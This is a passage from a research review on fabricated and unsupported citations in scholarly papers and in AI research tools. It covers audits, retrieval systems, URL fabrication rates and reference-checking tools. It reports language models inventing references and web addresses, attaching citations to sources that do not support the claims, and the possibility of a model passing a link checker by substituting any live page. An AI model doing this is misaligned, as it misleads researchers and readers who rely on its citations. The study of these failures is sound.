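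The two teams also set different thresholds. Topaz and colleagues judged each reference separately and excluded doubtful cases. About 91% of the references they classified as fabricated really were, but Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that they did not estimate how many their system missed. Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the old level, which would include any increase in citations to real but obscure works. The Lancet count is therefore close to a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low.

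Journalists who checked a smaller sample by hand found a rate between those of the two audits, closer to the higher one. *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI took more than 4,000 publications from 2025, across all subjects, from five large publishers. Software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists examined the top 100. Naddaf and Quill report that 65 of these contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 were false alarms and 13 remained unclear. That is about one in 62 publications in the whole sample, compared with one in 458 in the Lancet audit for the same year. If the rate held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The real rate may be higher, because the software also flagged a few hundred publications that the journalists did not check.

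### Conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review thousands of papers in a few months. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three large conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They focused on references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, because such works should be easy to find. Software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked those references by hand, stopping at the first fake in each paper.

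The researchers found 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). ACL 2025 had 86, or 1.9% of its papers. EMNLP, the last conference of that year, had 154, or 3.7%, and about two thirds of these were in its most selective tracks. The researchers also counted corrupted references, where a similar paper existed but at least two details, such as the authors and the page numbers, matched no reliable source. But they missed any fakes among references to other journals and conferences.

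GPTZero, which makes software to catch fake references, reported 100 of them in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. According to AI Beat (2026), they were spread over 53 papers. The count includes only confirmed cases, so it is weak evidence of how common fake references are.

Computing education, a much smaller field, shows a similar rise. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all in the most recent part of the data. The field's SIGCSE conference had three hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. One of the 30 has the title and venue of a real paper but lists entirely the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. Zhao and colleagues' software would have accepted it because the title is real.

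### Language models, paper mills and ordinary mistakes

Ordinary carelessness does not easily explain the increase. Topaz and colleagues cite reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, but these are typically misspelt names and wrong years, not references to works that don't exist. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of unmatched references barely changed until late 2022.

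OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but the steepest rise in invented references began only in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. Publication time can't explain the whole delay, because Zhao and colleagues found the same delay on arXiv and bioRxiv, where preprints appear almost immediately. They suggest that researchers first used language models to polish their prose, and only later used AI search and research agents to collect citations.

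Zhao and colleagues also estimated from the wording of arXiv abstracts how much authors had relied on language models. Subfields that used them more had higher rates of fabricated references (correlation 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. This evidence is only correlational, and authors in a hurry may both use a model more and check their references less.

Some authors have explained how false references got into their papers. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, a Chinese-language article about retractions, describe a *PNAS* commentary on the ageing brain whose authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and did not check the results. Most of the dozen or so references in the published version could not be found in public databases. Naddaf and Quill report that a paper in a dental journal cited a distorted version of a preprint by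 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who searches for fabricated papers. One of the paper's authors traced the citation to a suggestion from ChatGPT.

Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, probably also contribute. Topaz and colleagues found two authors who shared 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on topics as different as gene-editing tests and gut bacteria. That is fewer than two per paper on average, so a paper from a mill can look much like one by a careless author. This weakens Zhao and colleagues' argument that, because the fakes are thinly spread over many papers, a few bad actors can't be responsible for most of the increase. Mills can also use language models, in which case both explanations are true.

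A fake reference can also spread without a model. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may copy one from Google Scholar or from reference-management software. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Language models are the most likely main cause of the increase, but a fake reference in a particular paper doesn't prove that its authors used a model.

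### Penalties and the dispute over retraction

In May 2026, as 404 Media reported, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and comments left in the text by a model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can apply for reinstatement after the year. arXiv may then accept only their peer-reviewed work, usually until they have submitted three such papers. All co-authors who agreed to be listed share responsibility. Sigurðsson describes the ban as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

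Research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The moderators' workload is growing. By October 2026 arXiv had limited each author to two new submissions a month, and Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years. Zhao and colleagues' data end before the ban, so they can't show whether it deters anyone.

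Conferences can reject a paper with invented references before it appears. For ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. Naddaf and Quill report that about 1,000 submissions contained flagged references. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many papers they rejected for this reason.

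Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions containing hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and she does not allow the authors to resubmit.

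Publishers have been slower to deal with papers already in print. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on the ageing brain in July. In November, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by a journal's own editors, who could not explain how the fake references had got into it (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026). A Springer Nature journal had left a pharmacy paper unchanged for a year, although it cites a non-existent *Nature* article attributed to one of Retraction Watch's founders (Retraction Watch, *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference*, 2026).

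Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on the Lancet audit that journals should retract every paper with a hallucinated reference. They wrote that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that retractions might make others check more carefully. Topaz disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that retraction is right when the fake references are central to the conclusions, and gave the example of a paper in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. He prefers a correction for one or two incidental fakes. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, so the stricter rule would lead to more than 2,500 retractions. Editors would also have to check each case by hand first, because about one in eleven references the audit classified as fabricated was not.

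David Resnik, an ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks the decision should depend on how the paper uses the reference. He and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University have proposed treating invented references as research misconduct when they serve as data, as they do in a literature review. This distinction could affect many papers, since Topaz and colleagues found a 57% higher rate of fabricated references in review articles than in other papers. The publisher PLOS does not automatically treat invented references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, which is for the author's institution to establish.

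The disagreement is partly about what a fake reference shows. Some researchers who commented on Retraction Watch's report regard a fake reference as proof that the authors never read the work they cite, and would no longer trust anything else in the paper. That inference is often reasonable. But the references in the *PNAS* commentary began as a list of PubMed identifiers, so at least some of the fake ones may have replaced real papers that its authors had meant to cite.

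## Does searching the literature first prevent these errors?

Most of the fabrication rates above come from models that worked from memory, without searching. Invented papers are rare in systems that take their references from retrieved documents, and in some tests they disappear. But these systems still cite real papers for claims that the papers don't contain, and some commercial products make up web addresses even though they can search.

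### From a question to a cited answer

OpenScholar is a free system for answering research questions, built mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The figures below come from the preprint describing its design, *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024). *Nature* has since accepted the paper, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

The system starts by turning the request into search queries. OpenScholar searches with the original question and also uses a language model to pick keywords from it, because the Semantic Scholar catalogue handles long questions badly. This step removes no errors, and it can cause an invented gap. If the keywords miss a paper that uses other terms, as Brandt's does, the later steps can't recover it.

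Next, the system retrieves candidate passages. Its own index covers 45 million open-access papers, cut into more than 230 million passages of 250 words. A retriever like the one Lewis and colleagues built selects the 100 passages closest to the question. OpenScholar adds the abstracts of the ten most cited papers for each keyword on Semantic Scholar, and ten results from a web search of academic sites. All these candidates come from existing documents, so the model no longer has to make up a reference. However, favoring highly cited papers makes the system less likely to include specialist articles like those the student needs, and it gets at most the abstract of a paper behind a paywall.

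Paywalls can keep AI tools from finding much of the relevant literature. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review had identified 102. The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42. After the researchers logged in to their university library, Codex found 82 and Anthropic's Claude Code went from 15 to 79, so most of the articles these two tools had missed were ones they couldn't access.

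The third step is reranking. The retriever processes the question and each passage separately, which is fast but imprecise. A second model, the reranker, processes the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. This removes off-topic passages that might otherwise end up as unsupported citations. OpenScholar's reranking also gives extra weight to highly cited papers, which again puts obscure ones at a disadvantage.

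For a question that needs several papers, the system then selects ten passages to give the writing model, with no more than three from any one paper. When Asai and colleagues gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B more than ten passages, its answers became less correct and its citations less accurate. Selection also removes context. A passage from the orchard study might report that noise reduced visits without repeating that the insects were honeybees on apple trees, which makes over-generalisation more likely.

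The model then writes a draft with numbered markers that point to the passages. It lists up to three improvements, such as adding results on a neglected topic. It searches again if necessary and revises the draft. Revision can supply missing material, but the model may still claim more than a passage supports or add something from memory.

In the last step, the model looks for uncited claims that need a citation and attaches a suitable passage to each. This reduces the number of uncited claims, but a passage found afterwards is not necessarily where the claim came from. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a grounded model and found that such a model can attach a citation to a statement whether or not the statement came from the cited passage. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the document.

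### OpenScholar against models without retrieval

Asai and colleagues had models without retrieval answer research questions and list the papers they relied on. GPT-4o invented 78.7% of the papers it listed in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. The rates for two Llama models were between 78% and 98%. OpenScholar, running on a specially trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, listed no invented papers. Its design almost guarantees this, because its citation markers can only point to retrieved passages. Naser found much lower rates for newer commercial models, so this comparison overstates how much retrieval would help today.

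The researchers also measured whether the citations supported the text. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are adequately cited. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are not redundant. Citation F1 combines the two into one score that is high only if both are high. Correctness measures how well an answer covers the points that experts expected. The table gives citation F1 and correctness, each out of 100, for 100 computer-science questions.

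| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| The same, without reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| The same, without feedback and revision | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| The same, without the final citation step | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Reranking contributes most. Without it, the full system has a lower citation score than GPT-4o with simple retrieval, presumably because it gathers more candidates and has no good way to sort them. The small trained model reached a citation F1 of 47.9, better than OpenScholar with GPT-4o, although its answers were less correct. But a score below 50 means that many statements or citations failed the test. The test is somewhat strict, since it can fail a sentence whose citation is in an adjacent sentence.

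On 108 questions, experts nevertheless preferred answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o to answers written by other experts 70% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone. OpenScholar's answers were more than twice as long as the experts', but shortened versions still won or tied in 75% of comparisons. These preferences are poor evidence that the citations were sound, because in a sample of 59 explanations that experts gave for their choices, only 9% mentioned citations, while 29% mentioned how much the answer covered.

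### Web addresses that never existed

Most commercial products search the open web, and some can write an address that the search never returned. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens. They took about 23,000 web addresses from reports by ten models and agents with web access and used a program to request each page. If a page failed to load, the program checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified the address as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as fabricated if it had none.

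Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were fabricated, depending on the system, and between 5.4% and 18.5% did not load. Rao and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count a page as dead if it blocked automated visitors. But a real page that the archive never saved would count as fabricated, so the rates could be too low or too high. The systems date from 2024 and 2025.

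The two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research accounts for the entire difference. It had the highest rate of all and supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, while OpenAI's agent fabricated only 3.5%. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale, as expected if it had copied them from a slightly outdated search index. Four OpenAI models with ordinary search had no stale links, so all their dead links were apparently invented. These models may have composed addresses from memory, although the samples were small (about 300 to 400 addresses each).

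To correct the problem, the researchers wrote a short program called urlhealth, which sorts links into live, stale, probably fabricated and unknown. They gave it as a tool to three models answering 435 questions, so that each model could test its links and replace the bad ones before finishing. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

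The improvement is real, but "under 1%" is probably too low. In the paper's detailed breakdown, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses still look fabricated, perhaps because the breakdown includes addresses the model proposed and later dropped. Another 10% to 20% of addresses remained unknown, mostly because websites blocked the program. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown addresses from uncorrected answers in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share of unknown addresses was dead after correction, roughly 1% to 3% of all addresses were still broken.

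The tool also works only if the model acts on its results. The much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were broken. The tool doesn't test whether a page supports the claim it is cited for, so a model could pass by replacing a fabricated address with any live page on the same topic.

### Sources that do not support the text

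Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search engines and research agents in August 2025. About half were debate questions, and experts contributed the rest. The researchers split each answer into statements and had a language model judge whether each source supported each statement. This let them count the statements that none of the listed sources supported, and the citations whose source supported the statement.

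| Product | Relevant statements with no supporting source | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The worst figures should be read with some caution. The first column covers only statements that the judging model considered relevant to the question. Perplexity's two figures are compatible only if nearly all its accurate citations were attached to statements judged irrelevant. The judging model also agreed only moderately with human annotators (correlation 0.62).

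The difference between the two GPT-5 products suggests that the software around a model matters as much as the model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in *ReportBench*, where they asked systems to write surveys on topics that published surveys already covered. OpenAI's Deep Research ran on the model o3, and its cited statements matched their sources 78.9% of the time. When the researchers connected o3 to a search engine themselves, the figure was only 31.4%. They allowed o3 only five tool calls per survey, which may explain part of the difference.

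DeepTRACE also illustrates how a measure of support can overstate reliability. About 15% of the sources would not load, because of a paywall or a missing page, and the researchers left them out of calculations that required the text. Suppose that a report has 100 citations, that 15 links fail, and that 68 of the remaining 85 pages support the text. If an evaluator ignores the failed links, support is 68 out of 85, or 80%. But a reader who clicks on every link can confirm only 68 out of 100. In general,

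share of all citations that a reader can confirm = share of links that load × share of loaded pages that support the text

If 15% of the citations in GPT-5 Deep Research led to excluded pages, its 79.1% would fall to 67% if none of those pages supported the claims they were cited for, or rise to 82% if all of them did. A page behind a paywall may well support the claim, but a fabricated address can't, so leaving out fabricated addresses always makes a system look better and may remove the claims that the model invented. In the other column of the table, exclusions make a system look worse, because DeepTRACE would count a statement as unsupported if its only source was behind a paywall.

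*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether links worked and whether the linked pages supported the claims, using 14 newer models connected to the same kind of research agent. For the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on support (54%) than the older Opus 4.5 (77%). The test may be too harsh, because it treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for all the uncited sentences before it and counted uncertain verdicts as failures.

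Onweller and colleagues found that sources supported a smaller share of a model's claims when it searched more. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools only twice, sources supported 79% of its claims. The figure was 46% with ten uses and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell less, from 80% to 58%. More than 92% of links worked throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that the model confuses or blends facts from too many pages. An agent that searches more may also write more specific claims, which are harder to support.

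### Which agent made the mistake?

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. An error can arise at any of these stages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the stage where an error arose and applies it to three open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

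The method compares what each agent wrote with what that agent received. It starts from a sentence in the report whose citations don't support it. If the sentence doesn't follow from the orchestrator's input, or if the orchestrator lost its citations, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. Otherwise, it follows the supporting text back to the agent that wrote it and repeats the test, until it finds a fault or reaches an original document. To exclude fabricated addresses, the researchers checked citations against a log of the pages each system had retrieved and discarded any that weren't in it.

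They distinguish four errors. Suppose the bumblebee student's orchestrator receives a note, citing Okafor and Lind, that honeybees visited fewer apple blossoms. If it writes that all bees avoid roads, that is a hallucination. If it repeats the finding but drops the citation, the output is uncited. If it combines the orchard study with Tanaka's experiment but cites only one of them, the citations are insufficient. If it uses a different note that never had a citation, it relies on uncited input.

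On 20 research tasks, citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them in AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator was responsible for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and 100% in TrajectoryKit's. AI-Q's figure is surprising because only 31% of the sentences sampled from its orchestrator were faulty, compared with 71% of those from its researcher agents. The orchestrator's share is high partly because much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report. The method for tracing errors also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first fault, so if the orchestrator and another agent both damage a claim, the error is attributed to the orchestrator.

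Most of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of the source, which prevents readers from checking the claim but doesn't make it false. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, made more serious errors: in 95% of them, the content itself lacked support, often because the orchestrator had invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a real source that did not contain it.

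Agents that condensed a single document made far fewer mistakes than those that combined several. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62% of the summaries of all the results of a search. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried replacing the researcher agents' notes with extracts from the original pages. In a separate test, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points, from 64.5% to almost 70% on a set of 50 tasks. The standard errors were three to four points, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

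### Do fabricated references become unsupported citations?

These results suggest that retrieval may just replace fabricated references with real ones that don't support the claim. To test this, researchers could give the same model the same questions with and without search, and sort every citation as fabricated, real but unsupportive, or supportive. If retrieval does replace one error with the other, there should be fewer fabricated citations and more unsupportive ones with search than without it.

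The OpenScholar experiments come close to this design. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B cited an average of 5.2 papers per answer in computer science, of which 4.8 did not exist, so at most 0.4 were real papers that failed to support the text. OpenScholar's trained version of the model cited 9.7 papers, all real. If its citation F1 of 47.9 means that about half of those citations supported the text, then almost five per answer did and about five did not. By this rough estimate, supporting and non-supporting citations to real papers both increased by about the same amount as fabricated references disappeared. The estimate shows only the direction of the change, because the extra training also contributed and F1 is not exactly a share of citations.

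SourceCheckup, a medical study, had similar results. Rao and colleagues report that when its models had no web access, only 40% to 70% of the web addresses they gave were valid, while models with web access fabricated none. But Al Kalbani and colleagues note that sources still failed to support about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search. These figures don't show that unsupported citations were rarer without web access, so they don't establish that web search replaces one kind of error with another.

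Models that search first can still produce unsupported citations. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and others in which up to 57% of the citations from grounded models were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model wrote from memory and then cited a document that seemed to match. These citations can still be valid, but when the document doesn't support the claim, writing from memory has produced an unsupported citation instead of a fabricated one.

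In tests of 2026 systems, fabricated references were rare, but other citation errors remained. These tests did not include the same models without search, so they don't show how much searching helped. *BizSage* (2026) compares three research agents on business topics. One had no invented references among 894, and the other two had two and five. But about 40% of the real works cited by one agent, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields, an error that checking only whether each work exists would not catch.

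Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in the five searches they scored, or in reviews that three tools wrote from the 102 articles. A sixth search, which they excluded because Google's NotebookLM had used the published answers, named one article that does not exist. The remaining errors were harder to spot. Two search reports gave real articles the wrong titles, and NotebookLM attributed a sentence from a referee's comment on a manuscript to the article itself.

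The tools also had trouble judging how much an article said about the subject. All three recognised the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth, but they put between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions in the same category. This could easily hide a research gap, since a question looks well studied if every paper that mentions it counts as a study of it. One review claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt had told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it.

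Even a citation that supports its claim can mislead, because the cited paper may be wrong. One of the reviews described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer of air, as several of the articles do. In the original 1968 definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

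## How do tools check a reference, and how well do they work?

Invented references are rare when a language model searches first, but authors still submit papers that contain them, and few people look up every reference by hand. Rao and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify references from AI, yet 42% pasted in ready-made entries without checking, and 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Programs can do much of this checking. The best ones catch nearly all fabricated references, but most also flag many genuine ones. Checking whether a real paper supports a claim is a separate and harder task.

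### From a reference list to a verdict

A checker first extracts the references from the manuscript. This is easy if the authors supply the LaTeX source, the code from which many scientists typeset their papers. It is harder with a PDF, where a program may lose spaces or mistake part of a table for a reference. The checker then splits each reference into fields, such as authors, title, year and DOI. Some tools do this with fixed rules, while the tool described in *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla and Lee, 2026) uses a language model.

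Next, the checker looks for the work in several catalogues, because none is complete. Naser queried three of them in turn. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register a DOI. OpenAlex covers more preprints and open-access papers, and Semantic Scholar adds works in computer science and biomedicine. Naser's program compared each reference with the closest records and calculated a score:

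score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Each of the three measures runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose the made-up orchard study by Okafor and Lind is titled "Traffic noise reduces honeybee visits", and a model cites it as "Traffic noise reduces honeybee foraging in orchards". The titles share four of eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. If the authors and year are correct, the score is 30 + 20 + 20 = 70.

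Naser's program treated a score of 80 or more as a confirmed match and 65 to 79 as a probable one. The orchard reference is therefore a probable match but not a confirmed one. The study exists but the reference gets its title wrong, so whether it should pass depends on the purpose of the check. Under the program's weights, a reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80 and counts as confirmed.

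To test the thresholds, Naser had another model search the web for 75 references from each band. All 75 confirmed references were real, but so were eight of the 75 that scored below 65. A low score therefore justifies further checking but doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated.

Many checkers therefore send doubtful cases to a slower search. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) describes RefChecker, a tool that searches the web only for references it can't resolve in the catalogues. One large scan cost about four cents per paper. The tool presented in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first checks a store of references it has already verified, then searches the web, and consults Google Scholar and publishers' pages only if the case is still unresolved.

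People make the final check. According to ICLR (2026), at least three people reviewed every paper that the conference's software had flagged, and authors could appeal. The organisers of ACL 2026 found non-existent works cited in more than 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected those papers after experts confirmed the findings.

### Genuine references that look fake

Errors in extracting references can produce many false alarms. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, from January 2026, reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be resolved. The corrected version used the papers' LaTeX files instead of PDFs and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The original program had sometimes lost the space after a DOI and treated the DOI and the following text as one identifier, which did not resolve. None of the 939 citations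 it flagged was fabricated. The second audit automatically located 652 of them as real works, and another 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables and captions. The original program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, including three that contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

Tools also raise false alarms about works that the catalogues don't cover. Of the 326 references left for manual review in the same re-audit, 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar material, and 19 were scholarly works missing from the catalogues. Many older books cause the same problem because they have no DOI. When Zhao and colleagues removed non-academic sources, the share of references they could not match fell by more than half.

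Title matching can fail when a title has been translated. ICLR's software flagged papers whose authors had translated a foreign title into English. If the two titles share no words, even a reference with the correct authors and year scores only 40 on Naser's scale. Preprints are hard to match because authors may rename a paper after posting it, and its year and venue often change on publication. To allow for renaming, the re-audit compared each cited title with both the first and latest titles on arXiv. It also recorded "not found" separately from "not checked", since a catalogue's failure to respond is not evidence about whether a work exists.

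Some fakes look genuine to a checker. Nine of the 13 fabrications in the re-audit combined details of real publications. One had the correct arXiv identifier for a paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own output, but its authors were invented and "with GPT-4" had been added to the title. Looking up that identifier leads to a real paper on the right subject. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, mainly because the program couldn't find the real works from the altered titles. Neralla and Lee's tool had the same weakness. It caught most of the confirmed fakes from NeurIPS 2025, but those it missed each closely resembled a single real paper.

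### Why most flags can be wrong

A small false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if fabricated references are rare. Suppose that a checker catches all 4,046 fabricated references that the Lancet audit found among 97.1 million, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. That adds about 97,000 wrong flags, so only 4% of all flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

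where p is the share of references that are fabricated, d is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. At the Lancet audit's rate, even a perfect detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 24,000 for half of its flags to be right.

The result depends heavily on p, the share of references that are fabricated, which is uncertain. If Zhao and colleagues are right that 0.27% of recent references in PubMed Central are fabricated, about 73% of the same checker's flags would be correct. Flags are also more likely to be correct in submissions than in published papers, because submissions contain more fabricated references.

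The Lancet audit did much better than the hypothetical checker. About 91% of its flags were correct, and it wrongly flagged roughly four references per million. Retraction Watch reports that the researchers used AI to set aside harmless discrepancies such as abbreviated titles, but strict filters may also discard fabricated references.

### Tests of current checkers

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on 2,526 references, mostly from machine learning. They made most of the false references by altering real ones, for example by swapping the author lists of two papers. They also asked language models to judge references without looking anything up. The last column of the table applies the formula above to a conference where 2% of references are false, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic.

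| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI look-up only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

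Access to databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references but also caused more false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although real papers are often missing from some databases. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or if its details contradict a record.

The combination in the last row avoids much of the problem by using a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, to settle the clear cases and passing only uncertain ones to a language model. But Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking.

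Models that judge from memory are also more likely to flag genuine papers published after their training. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. Two Claude models did not show this increase, but their training data may have included these papers.

Testing a checker on artificial errors can make it look better than it is. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 genuine references in a set built around artificial fakes, but 48% of 2,889 genuine references in a set collected from real manuscripts and catalogues. GPTZero's commercial checker flagged 17% of the genuine references in the first set and 47% in the second. This jump in false alarms is a reason not to rely on the artificial set, although Shi and colleagues regard it as realistic because GPTZero caught about 72% of the fakes in both sets. Their own system caught 95% of the real-world fakes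 and flagged 5% of the genuine references. Like bibtex-updater, it still needs independent testing.

Chatbots can do worse than chance at judging whether a reference is real. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and let them search. On average, the models judged 38% correctly. The best, ERNIE, reached 56%, but it flagged 88% of the valid references as invalid, along with all the invalid ones.

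In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compared five open tools, none of them their own. They manually checked 104 references from three documents and found problems in 33.

| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
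| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references. HalRef flagged genuine references about as often as problematic ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart in this test. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. The results do include errors from reading PDFs, which a benchmark of clean references leaves out. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool designed to run offline on an ordinary laptop, so a reviewer can use it without uploading a confidential manuscript.

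Tools disagree partly because they define a bad reference differently. Badalova and Mayr counted wrong DOIs and outdated publication details as problems. Russinovich and colleagues count only non-existent works and seriously wrong author lists, and ignore differences in venue or year. Even under this narrower definition, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS 2025 contained at least two references that were likely fake. Kim and colleagues found that a different checker ranked first when real works with wrong details were excluded from the definition.

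An automatic search can leave many references to check by hand. In *Testing Our Foundations*, programs flagged 464 suspicious references in computing education, and the researchers searched for each one manually. A real reference may have no match because of a gap in the catalogue, an extraction error or unusual formatting.

### Replacing the details instead of flagging them

When a cited paper is real, a program can replace wrong details with those in the publisher's record. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with BibTeX, a format that stores each part of a reference in a labelled field. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for BibTeX entries. All three models could search the web.

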